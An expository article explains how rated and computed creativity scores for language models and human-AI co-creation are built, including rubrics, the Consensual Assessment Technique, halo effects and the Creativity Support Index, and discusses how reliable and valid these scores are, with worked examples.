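# Rated creativity and co-creativity scores for language models: how they are made and how reliable they are

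## What a rated creativity score is

A rated creativity score is a number for how creative someone judged a piece of work to be. Psychologists have long used such scores to compare people, and researchers now use them to compare language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Raters read what a model wrote and mark it on a written scale, and researchers combine the marks into an index that gives each model one number. Demand for these scores comes from how people use the models. Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, an overview of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, that creative tasks are among the most common things people do with AI, while benchmarks have mostly tested accuracy or productivity.

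Most researchers define a creative work as one that is both original and effective, meaning useful or fit for its purpose. In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco (2026) report that this "standard definition" is widely accepted, but that there is no consensus on how to turn it into a number. Other definitions mostly use the same two criteria. According to *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems*, Sarkar and Chakrabarti analysed more than 200 definitions and could group their criteria into novelty and value.

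The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds surprise as a third condition. She also distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A schoolchild who works out something already in the textbooks is creative only in the psychological sense.

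A marker can check a sum against the right total, but creativity has no answer key, because originality depends on what else exists and usefulness depends on whose purposes count. An early definition by Stein, quoted in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, includes the audience. It defines a creative work as a novel one "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying by a group" at some point in time. *Intelligence and Creativity* reports the objection that such definitions capture only recognised achievement and miss the process behind it. This objection matters less to someone who only wants to compare finished texts, but it does show that the measurement takes place in the observer, which is why researchers ask observers for ratings.

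The definition of creativity can determine a result before rating begins. Kim and Runco multiply the components of creativity, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. They allow "intentionality" as an optional component and set it to zero for anything an AI system made alone. With intentionality included, a story a model wrote alone scores zero however original and useful it is, while a story that a person directed and a model helped write keeps its score. Studies that compare language models generally leave intentionality out and rate only the product.

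### From a prompt to a ranking

In the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, people list unusual uses for a common object, such as using a brick as a paperweight or to break a window. The test is meant to measure divergent thinking, which is producing many different answers to an open question. It is still heavily used. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), for example, compared 240 people's uses for a brick with those of 66 language models.

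*Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this kind, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for alternative uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. Forty-two students in Amsterdam had already done the same task. For the tin can, GPT-3 suggested a night light and one student suggested a mirror.

The prompt named the object and asked for nine or ten creative uses. The researchers chose its wording and the model's settings after trial runs to see what scored best, whereas the students got minimal instructions. Such a study therefore tests a system, meaning a model together with its prompt, and a new prompt makes a new system. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) raised AUT originality by 26.1% without changing the model, by having it answer as a varied set of invented personas.

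Each use on the list is one output. Stevenson and colleagues translated the students' Dutch answers into English and removed numbering and stock phrases to make the two sources hard to tell apart. Two trained raters then used a rubric, or written scoring instructions, to rate each answer from 1 to 5 on originality, utility and surprise. They did not know who or what had produced it.

Suppose the two raters had given the marks below. The marks are invented; the outputs are real.

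| Output | Originality | Utility | Surprise | Mean of all three | Mean without surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night light | 2, 3 | 5, 4 | 2, 2 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Mirror | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 3.33 | 3.25 |

A simple index extends this averaging to everything a system produced:

index = sum of all ratings ÷ (outputs × dimensions × raters)

Sorting the systems by their index gives the ranking. In the table, the mirror ranks first if the index includes surprise, and the night light ranks first if it does not, with the same ratings in both cases. The dimensions also conflicted in the real data. The students scored higher on originality and, narrowly, on surprise, while GPT-3 scored higher on utility. In both groups, more original answers tended to be less useful (correlations of −.56 and −.61). Stevenson and colleagues kept the three dimensions separate and judged the students more creative,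 arguing that originality generally weighs more. Anyone who publishes a single index has to build a similar decision about weights into the calculation.

Every step in producing a score varies between studies. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) collected ten independent human ratings for each item. *Artificial muses* (2023) used six human raters and one specially trained model, and averaged each creator's answers separately for each object. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) ranked 83 models on 67 text datasets. For datasets that needed ratings, it used LLM judges, which are language models acting as raters, and corrected for the more lenient ones before averaging.

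Turning an index into a ranking can hide differences between tasks. On the leaderboard in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), the overall score equals the plain average of three task scores. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first with 55.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 52.0, yet Opus beats Sol on two of the three tasks and falls behind overall because of the third.

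### Four things that people call a creativity score

All of these studies score what a model produces by itself, but people who work with a model usually care more about whether its contributions improve their own work. A well-placed question or a blunt objection can do that without being creative. Singla and colleagues say it is unclear whether making a model more creative on its own would make people more creative when they work with it, and they consider the focus on solo performance a major shortcoming of current benchmarks. Usefulness also depends on when it is measured. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which people performed worse unaided after a session with an AI system than they had before it, so a tool could improve someone's current draft but harm their later work.

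A third quantity is the quality of what the partners make together. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges to rate 1,212 short solutions to problems such as saving water. The solutions came from pairs of people, pairs of GPT-4 agents, and GPT-4 working alone. The paired agents beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. Ratings like these apply only to the finished text, so they don't show which partner contributed what. In one condition, an agent also scored each draft out of ten and sent it back for revision until it scored a ten. Those scores only guided the revisions, and the researchers based their results on the human judges' ratings.

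Users can also report on the collaboration themselves. Luan and colleagues asked their human participants afterwards how they had found it, and in questionnaires such as the Creativity Support Index, users rate how well a tool supported them. These reports may not match the quality of the product. *Partnering with Generative AI* lists a weaker sense of ownership among the side effects of creating with AI, so a person might produce a better text but feel that it is less their own.

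There is no agreed "co-creativity index". The term could refer to any of the measures that involve a person, or to a blend of them, and "co-creativity" itself can mean different things. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Haase and Pokutta, 2024) distinguishes four levels of tool. A "digital pen", such as a painting program, contributes no ideas. A task specialist fills in a defined part, as when Adobe Firefly completes a picture. An assistant, such as a general chatbot, responds to the user's prompts, and a co-creator argues back and contributes as an equal. Expert ratings of a painting don't measure the creativity of the painting program, but they might partly reflect a co-creator's. Singla and colleagues still list benchmarks aimed at co-creation as a direction for future research, so for now a co-creativity score is hard to interpret without knowing who rated what.

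### Rated and computed indices

Some creativity scores, such as the Creativity Index, need no raters. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) designed this index in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* to estimate how much of a text one could assemble from snippets already on the web. A program takes every run of at least L consecutive words in the text and looks for it in a reference collection, which held 900 million web documents in the main experiments. The text's L-uniqueness is the share of its words that belong to no matching run.

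If exactly one five-word run in a ten-word sentence appears on the web, and none of its longer runs do, half the words are unique at L = 5, which gives 0.5. At L = 6 all the words are unique, which gives 1. The index adds up these values over a range of L. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that averages them instead. In that version, the sentence scores 0.83 over lengths 5 to 7 and 0.93 over lengths 5 to 11.

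Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher than language models on average. The scores depend on the reference collection. A famous text scores zero unless the researchers first remove copies of it from the collection, and a model trained on newer or private material missing from the collection looks more original than it is.

Lu, Liu and colleagues tested the index on sets of texts labelled "creative" or "uncreative". It separated human stories from model-written ones (0.72 against 0.53), but not unconventional from conventional solutions to practical problems (0.76 against 0.75), or accepted from rejected research papers (0.71 for both). An LLM judge separated the practical solutions (3.02 against 2.60 on a five-point scale) but not the papers. The index's result for stories may reflect who wrote them more than how creative they were,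 because all the human stories were labelled creative and all the model stories uncreative, and Lu, Sclar and colleagues had already shown that their index detects machine-written text well.

Computed measures can detect repetition across a set of answers, which even better raters would miss if they scored each answer alone. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticizes existing benchmarks for looking at samples in isolation. A model that gives every user the same good story can earn full marks each time, because the repetition is visible only across the whole set. Stevenson and colleagues dealt with this partly by hand. They sorted answers into categories and divided the number of categories by the number of answers, so five uses for a fork in two categories gave a "flexibility" of 0.4.

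Many published indices mix the two kinds. Of the 78 benchmarks that Beaty and colleagues assembled, 58 use a formula as their main metric, such as an exact match or word overlap with a reference text, 19 use LLM judges, and one uses a measure of distance in meaning.

### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters' scores for the same outputs agree. Validity is how well a score measures what its makers say it measures, which even perfect agreement between raters doesn't guarantee.

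Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. If three raters who had not read the play either all gave her line a 5 for originality, they would agree perfectly. Their scores would be right if they were meant to measure whether the idea was new to her, but wrong if they were meant to measure whether it was new in history, because Shakespeare wrote it first.

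This is a practical worry with language models because they are trained on so much text. When Stevenson and colleagues tried other creativity tests on GPT-3, some answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals. Raters who did not know those sources could easily agree that such an answer was brilliant.

Their AUT raters agreed well. With invalid answers removed, the intraclass correlation for originality, which is the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between outputs, was .78. The researchers' main stated limitation was still that the AUT may not measure creativity at all. Singla and colleagues add that nobody has yet validated the standard human tests for use on models.

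Agreement can also come from training. The two coders who produced the human scores in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) reached an agreement of .93 after practicing intensively until they matched expert raters. Such practice removes careless scoring, but it also gives both coders the same idea of originality, so they can agree closely even if that idea is mistaken.

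One way to test validity, which agreement alone can't establish, is to change something that ought to affect creativity and see whether the score moves. Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" on five tasks that a program scored for novelty and diversity. The average gain in score was 1.40 times the spread of gains between models. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in ten models produced a gain of only 0.34 on the same scale. This is the pattern one would hope for from a creativity measure.

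Lu, Sclar and colleagues gave ChatGPT several instructions to be bold and original and found no significant difference in its Creativity Index. The index may miss the kind of originality that such instructions produce, or the 2024 version of ChatGPT may not have become more original when asked. Raters would need to read the texts to determine which explanation is right.

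## What raters are asked to score

The simplest creativity rubric has a single question: how creative is this? Other rubrics have a dozen or more items, most of which don't mention creativity. Researchers may call either result a creativity score, but the two kinds of rubric can rank the same systems differently.

### Leaving creativity undefined

The one-question approach comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who began developing the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) in the late 1970s. Researchers still call it a "gold standard", for example in *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories*. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) defines a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. This definition looks circular. It assumes that people can recognize creativity even if they can't say which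 features make something creative.

*Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004) reprints the instructions that Baer gave to judges of children's stories. He told them to rate only creativity, though he acknowledged that it probably overlapped with other qualities, such as imagery, organization and perhaps grammar. The judges did not have to defend their ratings or define creativity.

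Baer and colleagues mailed 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders to 13 writers, editors, teachers and psychologists. They encouraged the judges to sort each kind of writing into piles of low, medium and high creativity, then to split each pile in two, which gave six levels. The judges did not discuss their ratings until everyone had finished. They still agreed well, with ratings from randomly chosen pairs of judges correlating at .76 on average for stories and .66 for poems.

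Hennessey and colleagues require judges to work alone, each seeing the products in a different random order. The researcher doesn't train the judges or give them criteria, so their agreement can't come from the researcher's coaching.

Judges also compare the products with one another rather than with the best work in the field, because ordinary participants' work would all look poor by that standard. A middling score therefore means average for the batch. If a much stronger model is added later, the older models' stories would probably get lower ratings even though the stories haven't changed, so anyone keeping a leaderboard of language models has to have the same judges rate new and old outputs together.

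Studies that claim to use the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) don't always follow these rules, so readers can learn little from the label about what the raters did. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, found panels of two to 134 judges, and at least one study in which the judges trained and discussed the task beforehand.

### Labels on the scale

An anchor is a written description of what a point on the scale means. Some anchors describe an item only relative to the others in the batch. In *Multimodal creativity assessments following acute and sustained microdosing of lysergic acid diethylamide*, 16 art teachers rated paper designs meant to look silly. They used a line from 0 to 10, with "One of the lowest" at 0, "Average" at 5 and "One of the highest" at 10. They first looked at ten randomly chosen designs to get a sense of the range.

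Other anchors describe the output. The four raters in *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance* scored answers to the Alternative Uses Task on a scale from 0 to 4 with a label for every point. A 0 meant a common, unoriginal use, a 2 meant "quite original and quite uncommon", and a 4 meant a highly original, rare one. Raters who follow these labels can give every answer in a dull batch a 0 or 1, whereas the art teachers' labels encourage raters to spread their scores even when the whole batch is dull. Descriptive anchors are therefore better for comparing batches, as long as different panels interpret the labels in the same way.

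These labels also in effect define creativity by tying it to rarity, so a common but clever use has no obvious place on the scale. Usefulness was only a minimum requirement. The raters marked impossible uses with a special code, and the researchers dropped those uses. The study cites the CAT as its method, although its raters had received a definition. The researchers also encouraged the raters to use the full range of the scale, which pushes them back toward comparing answers within the batch.

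### Splitting creativity into dimensions

Many rubrics for language models use four dimensions from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which the psychologist E. Paul Torrance published in 1966. Fluency is the number of meaningful ideas a person produces, flexibility is how many different categories the ideas fall into, originality is how unusual they are, and elaboration is how detailed they are. All four make sense for a list of uses for a fork. But a short story is a single output, so counting ideas doesn't work, and researchers have had to redefine the terms.

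For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) wrote 14 questions about short stories. For *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) wrote 12 questions about literary texts that are often only a sentence long, with three questions for each dimension. The table gives one question per dimension from each study.

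| Dimension | Original meaning | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Tourajmehr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Number of ideas | Does the end of the story feel natural and earned? | Does the sentence seem fluent and natural to a Persian reader? |
| Flexibility | Variety of ideas | Does the story contain turns that are both surprising and appropriate? | Does the sentence look at the topic from a new perspective? |
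| Originality | Rarity of ideas | Is the story an original piece of writing without any cliches? | Is the sentence creative and far from common clichés? |
| Elaboration | Amount of detail | Does the writer make the fictional world believable at the sensory level? | Does the sentence create a clear mental image in the reader? |

Fluency has changed the most. For stories it now covers pacing, coherence, figurative language and the ending, and for the Persian texts it covers grammar, naturalness and whether the sentence would suit a literary text or a conversation. Tourajmehr and colleagues chose this definition because Persian writers often put several ideas into one metaphor, so counting ideas would be ambiguous and culturally biased. A correct but dull sentence can therefore earn full marks for fluency, which counts as much as originality in their overall creativity score. Fluency scores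 from the two studies can't be compared with each other or with scores on Torrance's own test.

Individual items can also cause problems. One of the Persian originality questions is whether the sentence contains a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole, and a cliché such as comparing someone's eyes to stars would satisfy it. The researchers also favored texts with these devices when they collected the human writing, so they partly selected for a feature that earns originality points. Another question is whether the sentence resembles a famous saying or poem. A high score on that question indicates less originality, so anyone who reuses the rubric has to reverse it before averaging.

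Researchers choose how many dimensions raters score. The Human Creativity Benchmark has three scales, and *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 11 subjective dimensions of stories. Scoring more dimensions can show where a text is weak, which one global rating can't do. It also takes raters longer and replaces their own idea of creativity with the researchers' list of what matters.

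### Yes-or-no tests

Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited eight people with a background in creative writing, including professors, students, a novelist and a screenwriter. They proposed 126 ways to judge a story under Torrance's four headings, which the researchers merged into 14 questions. A rater answers each question with yes or no and writes a short justification. A story's score is the number of yes answers, from 0 to 14.

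The researchers chose yes/no answers because earlier work had found that the number of points on a scale did not affect its reliability or validity. But a single yes/no question can't separate a good ending from a superb one, so only the count across all 14 questions gives a graded score. Each rater also has to decide how good is good enough for a "yes". Two experts who both find an ending middling may give opposite answers, whereas on a five-point scale they might both have chosen a 3 or differed by a point.

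A yes/no question is also hard to answer when it combines two questions. The item about clichés covers both original writing and the absence of stock phrases. One expert wrote that a story by Anthropic's model Claude avoided overused expressions but had hackneyed ideas. We know about this conflict only because the expert had to explain the answer in writing.

Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories: 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote from one-sentence plot summaries of the magazine stories. The magazine stories passed 84.7% of the tests, against 30.0% for Claude, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5. These models are now several generations old, so the 2023 figures are no guide to current systems.

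The results for individual tests still help explain the rubric. A published story by a celebrated author can fail several tests, and even the *New Yorker* stories passed the character-development test only 61.1% of the time. Claude beat GPT-4 overall, yet GPT-4 did better on all three originality tests, with an average pass rate of 24% against Claude's 10%. Five of the 14 tests are about fluency and only three about originality, which helps a system that writes smoothly.

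### What goes into a total

A rubric made for one task can be more specific. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, asked 12 language models and five creative-writing students for an epic account of a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of the comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Each model wrote five stories and each student wrote one. Ten other creative-writing students rated the stories on ten items, each worth up to ten points.

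Five of the items cover general craft: readability, narrative elements such as imagery and dialogue, spelling and structure, plot, and creativity. The other five measure whether the story met the prompt's requirements, including the novelist's style, the epic genre, a credible fight and dark humor. Every item has the same guideline, in which 1 to 4 is "emerging", 5 to 8 is "competent" and 9 to 10 is "sophisticated". These bands are wide enough that two raters can agree a story is competent and still differ by three points.

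GPT-4 came first with 80.2 points out of 100, ahead of Claude with 74.4 and the students with 70.1. On the creativity item, though, the students came first, with 8.0 against GPT-4's 7.6. Taking the ten items apart shows where GPT-4's lead of 10.1 points came from:

| Item | GPT-4 | Students | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic genre | 8.1 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Credible fight | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Creativity | 7.6 | 8.0 | −0.4 |
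| Dark humor | 6.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| The other six items together | 50.0 | 44.5 | 5.5 |

More than half of GPT-4's lead in the total score came from two items about following the prompt. Reporting the total as a creativity score would put GPT-4 first, although the students scored higher on the creativity item itself. Neither ranking is secure, because the gap on the creativity item is small compared with the spread of the ratings, and the difference in totals was not statistically significant with only ten ratings per system.

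*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a similar problem with a 100-point rubric for Korean essays. Three undergraduates gave the models' essays a higher total than the students' essays, but a narrow set of formal criteria accounted for the difference, and ratings on those criteria clustered near the maximum. The study included only six student essays, so it is weak evidence about students in general. Its advice to report which criteria produce a total applies equally to stories.

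In 2023, models lost badly to humans in one study and matched or beat them in the other. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams think the main reason for the difference was the human writers. The students in their study had to write about a pterodactyl, as the models did, while the *New Yorker* authors in the other study had written whatever they liked and included a Nobel laureate. The rubrics also differed, but neither study tried both on the same stories, so the effect of the rubrics is unknown.

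### The halo effect

Splitting creativity into dimensions only helps if raters judge the dimensions separately. Often a rater who likes a story will score it higher on every dimension, including those that have little to do with why they liked it. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It can make a ten-item rubric little more informative than a single overall rating.

A small model shows how it affects the numbers. Suppose that a rater's mark for originality is the story's real originality, O, plus the rater's general liking, H, and that the mark for elaboration is the real elaboration, E, plus the same H. Suppose also that O, E and H are unrelated and that O and E vary equally. Then:

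correlation between the two marks = variance of H ÷ (variance of H + variance of O)

If the two qualities are unrelated and there is no halo, the correlation between their scores is 0. It rises to .50 if liking varies as much as real originality does, and to .75 if liking varies three times as much.

A high correlation between dimensions may be a sign of a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a story affects every mark, but it may also arise because skilled writers are good at several things at once. One check is to compare correlations within and between raters. Suppose Ann's originality marks correlate at .80 with her own elaboration marks but at only .30 with Ben's. If Ann and Ben agree well when they rate the same dimension, much of the difference probably comes from Ann's personal liking for certain stories. This check misses a halo that the raters share, such as when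 polished prose leads both of them to raise all their marks for the same stories.

When researchers use the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) on a new kind of task, Hennessey and colleagues want judges to rate technical quality as well as creativity, and aesthetic appeal where that makes sense. The researchers then run a factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, to check whether the creativity ratings are distinct from the others. In *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, for instance, judges rated the creativity, technical proficiency and aesthetic appeal of jazz solos on separate seven-point scales.

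The grouping of items can be debatable. *Research on the cultivation of sustainable development ability of higher vocational students* uses 12 of Amabile's items and puts "degree of effort" in the creativity group. It's hard to say how a rater should score effort for a poem that a language model generated in seconds.

Recent work on language models has begun to report such checks. *CLIN* (2026) had five people rate 200 of the Persian texts from 1 to 3, and published the correlation between every pair of its six human-rated dimensions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, predicts each rating with a statistical model and examines the pattern in the prediction errors. It compares the halo in language models' ratings with the halo in trained human raters' ratings.

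A halo effect may also have influenced the yes/no tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues found only moderate agreement on individual tests but strong agreement on the total number of passes, and took this as support for adding up the results. Adding them up cancels some random disagreement, but two experts who both disliked a story would also reach similar totals if each failed it on most tests, even if they failed it on different tests. The experts were not told who had written the stories, but when asked afterwards, they attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI. If they suspected this while reading, they could have been more inclined to fail those stories on every test.

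Raters don't always show a halo effect, in which their impression of one quality influences their scores for others. In the study by Stevenson and colleagues, originality and utility were negatively correlated, whereas a strong halo effect would produce a positive correlation.

### A rubric for scientific ideas

Anyone can judge whether a brick would work as a paperweight, but judging whether a scientific hypothesis is useful takes a specialist, because its usefulness depends on whether someone can test it and whether it's likely to be true. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used specialist raters and a rubric made for the purpose.

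The researchers started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a language model to extract the research puzzle and its background from each paper, and filtered out material that gave away the authors' own hypotheses. They then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone, and sent each author five clearly different hypotheses for their own paper. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of these supplied a total of 25,139 complete sets of ratings. The researchers found no sign that those who replied differed from those who didn't in age, productivity, citations or prior use of AI.

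The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and then said how likely they would be to pursue it in a new paper. Unlike judges in the CAT, they received definitions and had to pass a test on them. One question was whether it's more probable that exercise reduces heart disease or that two liters of soda a day improve memory in old age. Anyone who got a question wrong could not continue.

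Each quality scale had anchors at 1, 5 and 9. For novelty, 1 meant a rephrasing of the background, 5 meant some new but expected ideas, and 9 meant an unconventional idea that could have "new, impactful, and interesting implications" if correct. The top of the novelty scale therefore includes impact, which the standard definition of creativity would count as usefulness, so a strange but trivial hypothesis is hard to score.

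The scientists seemed to score each dimension separately. When a hypothesis was more similar to their own work, they rated it as more feasible and more likely to be true but less novel, whereas a simple halo effect would have raised all three scores.

Bao and colleagues examined what made scientists want to pursue an idea by comparing hypotheses rated by the same scientist, which removes differences between generous and harsh raters. With the other ratings held equal, one extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Social scientists put somewhat less weight on probability (0.27) than biologists and medical researchers did (0.33).

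An index that weights novelty and usefulness equally can therefore rank ideas differently from the scientists. Take two invented hypotheses, and let usefulness be the average of feasibility and probability:

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability | Usefulness | Equal-weight index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold idea | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Safe idea | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The index ranks the bold idea first, but by the scientists' own pattern, they would prefer the safe idea by about 0.76 points of willingness. The safe idea loses 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 points for its lower novelty and gains 4 × 0.31 = 1.24 for its higher probability. If we read the three coefficients as weights, novelty gets about 22% of the total, not half.

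That doesn't necessarily make 22% the right weight for a creativity index, because willingness to pursue an idea also depends on the rater and on what a failed experiment would cost. Bao and colleagues suggest that this cost is why life scientists are more cautious. More highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI ideas, even though they rated the ideas' quality much as others did. Scientists also preferred ideas close to their own work, even after accounting for their quality ratings. Together, the factors in the analysis explained only about 40% of the variation in willingness. A research group that wants a model to suggest its next project would learn more from adoption ratings by people in its own field than from an equal-weight index. Someone studying whether models can come up with unusual hypotheses should look at the novelty ratings on their own.

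## Scoring usefulness to a human partner

Researchers mostly judge how useful a tool is for creative work by asking the user. Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel (2025), in *Beyond Productivity*, reviewed 173 evaluations of creativity support tools, which include drawing programs, brainstorming systems and AI writing assistants. About 90% of the evaluations measured the user's experience, and 54% measured the quality of the work produced. Only 15% measured another benefit to the user, such as learning or well-being.

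### The Creativity Support Index

Fifty of the 173 evaluations used all or part of the Creativity Support Index (CSI), a questionnaire. Cherry and Latulipe (2014), in *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*, modeled it on a NASA questionnaire about workload. A user does a creative task with a tool and then rates 12 statements, two for each of six factors, from 0 ("Highly Disagree") to 10 ("Highly Agree").

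The user also says which factors matter for the task. Six factors make 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs, and the user picks the more important factor in each pair. A factor's weight is the number of times the user picks it, from 0 to 5, so the six weights always add up to 15. The score is then:

CSI = sum over the six factors of (first rating + second rating) × weight, ÷ 3

Someone who rates every statement 10 gets a score of 20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100. The scoring instructions use a scale of 0 to 10. One caption in the paper gives the scale as 1 to 10, but then the lowest possible score would be 10.

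Suppose a writer has outlined a short story with a chatbot. Her answers below are invented.

| Factor | What the statements cover | Ratings | Sum | Weight | Sum × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Being creative and expressive | 6, 7 | 13 | 5 | 65 |
| Exploration | Trying out and keeping track of ideas | 9, 8 | 17 | 4 | 68 |
| Results Worth Effort | Being satisfied with the result | 7, 8 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
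| Collaboration | Working with other people | N/A, N/A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Immersion | Forgetting about the tool | 5, 4 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Enjoyment | Liking the tool | 9, 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 187, so her score is 187 ÷ 3 = 62.3. She enjoyed the chatbot more than anything else about the task, but this adds nothing to the score because she never picked enjoyment as the more important factor.

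Collaboration is more of a problem because both statements refer to "other people". She marked them as not applicable, which the CSI software records as 0. If she had counted the chatbot as one of the other people and rated both statements 9, the factor would have added 36 to the sum, for a score of 74.3. The chatbot's help would have been the same, so the 12-point difference comes only from how she read "other people", a phrase Cherry and Latulipe wrote with tools like Google Docs in mind.

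Cherry and Latulipe advise researchers to keep the Collaboration factor even for solo work, so that scores stay comparable, and they strongly advise against rewording the statements. A researcher who changes "other people" to "the AI" might get a better question, but can no longer report the total as a CSI score.

Even an unmodified CSI score depends on the task and the user's expertise as well as the tool, and it can also depend on the partner. Sixteen people gave Google Docs an average score of 87.7 after using it to write a story with someone they believed was another online worker. The partner was actually a master's student in creative writing, whom the researchers had chosen so that everyone would have a good partner. The student's skill may therefore account for part of the score.

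Cherry and Latulipe tested the CSI's reliability by checking whether the same users would give the same answers again. Inter-rater reliability would be the wrong test because, unlike two raters judging the same text, two users can have different experiences with the same tool. Twelve people sketched with a simple drawing program twice, three weeks apart. The correlation between sessions was .64 for overall scores, .81 for Enjoyment and only .24 for Collaboration. They had been drawing alone, and many had left the Collaboration sliders in the middle because there was no "not applicable" box yet. The group's average barely changed (64.5 and 64.1), which suggests that the CSI is better at describing a group than an individual. All of these figures are rough because only 12 people took part.

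### Adapting the index to AI

The Mixed-Initiative Creativity Support Index (MICSI) is a version of the CSI for tools that can take the lead. It adds questions about communication, alignment, agency and partnership, which roughly cover whether users could get across what they wanted, whether the system's work fitted their goals, who was in control, and whether the system felt like a partner. Only two of the evaluations that Cox and colleagues reviewed used it. Researchers studying AI partners more often wrote their own questions, and the review found no validated measure of ownership or agency in their studies.

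The MICSI's topics suit AI tools better than a question about other people does, but a higher score may not always be better. A writer who wants an obedient assistant might rate a tool low on partnership and still be delighted with it. A designer would learn more from her separate answers than from her total score.

*Melete* (Murturi, Yee-King and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the original six factors are distinct when people use an AI tool. The tool, Melete, lets users design video-game levels. The user arranges a small sample grid, and an algorithm generates larger levels in the same style. Ninety-nine students each used three versions and filled in the CSI after each one, which gave 297 responses.

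If two factors are distinct, each should share more variance with its own statements than with the other factor. Collaboration accounted for 76% of the variance in its two statements on average, but it correlated at .918 with Enjoyment, so those two factors shared 84% of their variance (.918²). Collaboration also failed this test against Exploration. Murturi and colleagues conclude that students may have answered the statements for all three factors in much the same way.

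They suggest the wording of the statements or the students' opinions of AI as possible causes. Another possibility is that students working alone had no collaboration to report, so they marked those statements by how much they liked the program. That would be a halo effect like the one that can affect ratings of stories.

Dropping the three overlapping factors left Expressiveness, Immersion and Results Worth Effort, which passed the test. Murturi and colleagues report that the shorter version also fits the data better. This is limited support for it, because a model with half as many statements has less data to fit, and one standard measure of misfit fell only from .072 to .065. The 297 responses also contain less information than responses from 297 different people would.

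When factors overlap this much, the paired comparisons have little effect on the score. For example, a user who rates every statement 7 gets a CSI score of 70 whichever factors she picks in the comparisons.

The scores also varied between groups of students. In one experiment, 42 students gave all three versions of Melete, from a plain level editor to the full system, averages between 61 and 63. In a later one, 57 students gave the full system an average of 70, significantly higher than their averages for two versions in which ChatGPT built the sample grid. The full system's average rose by at least seven points, although the system and the task were apparently the same. The later students may have been more generous, or Melete may have looked better next to the ChatGPT versions.

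### What users report and what they produce

The Melete scores show that students felt less supported with ChatGPT, but not whether its levels were worse. A user's opinion of a partner can be a poor guide to the quality of the work. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* reports that the cognitive support people felt they got from a language model did not directly predict how creative they were. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues, 2026), 62 students thought up uses for objects with a human partner and with GPT-4. How competent and responsive the students found their partners did not reliably predict how original their ideas were.

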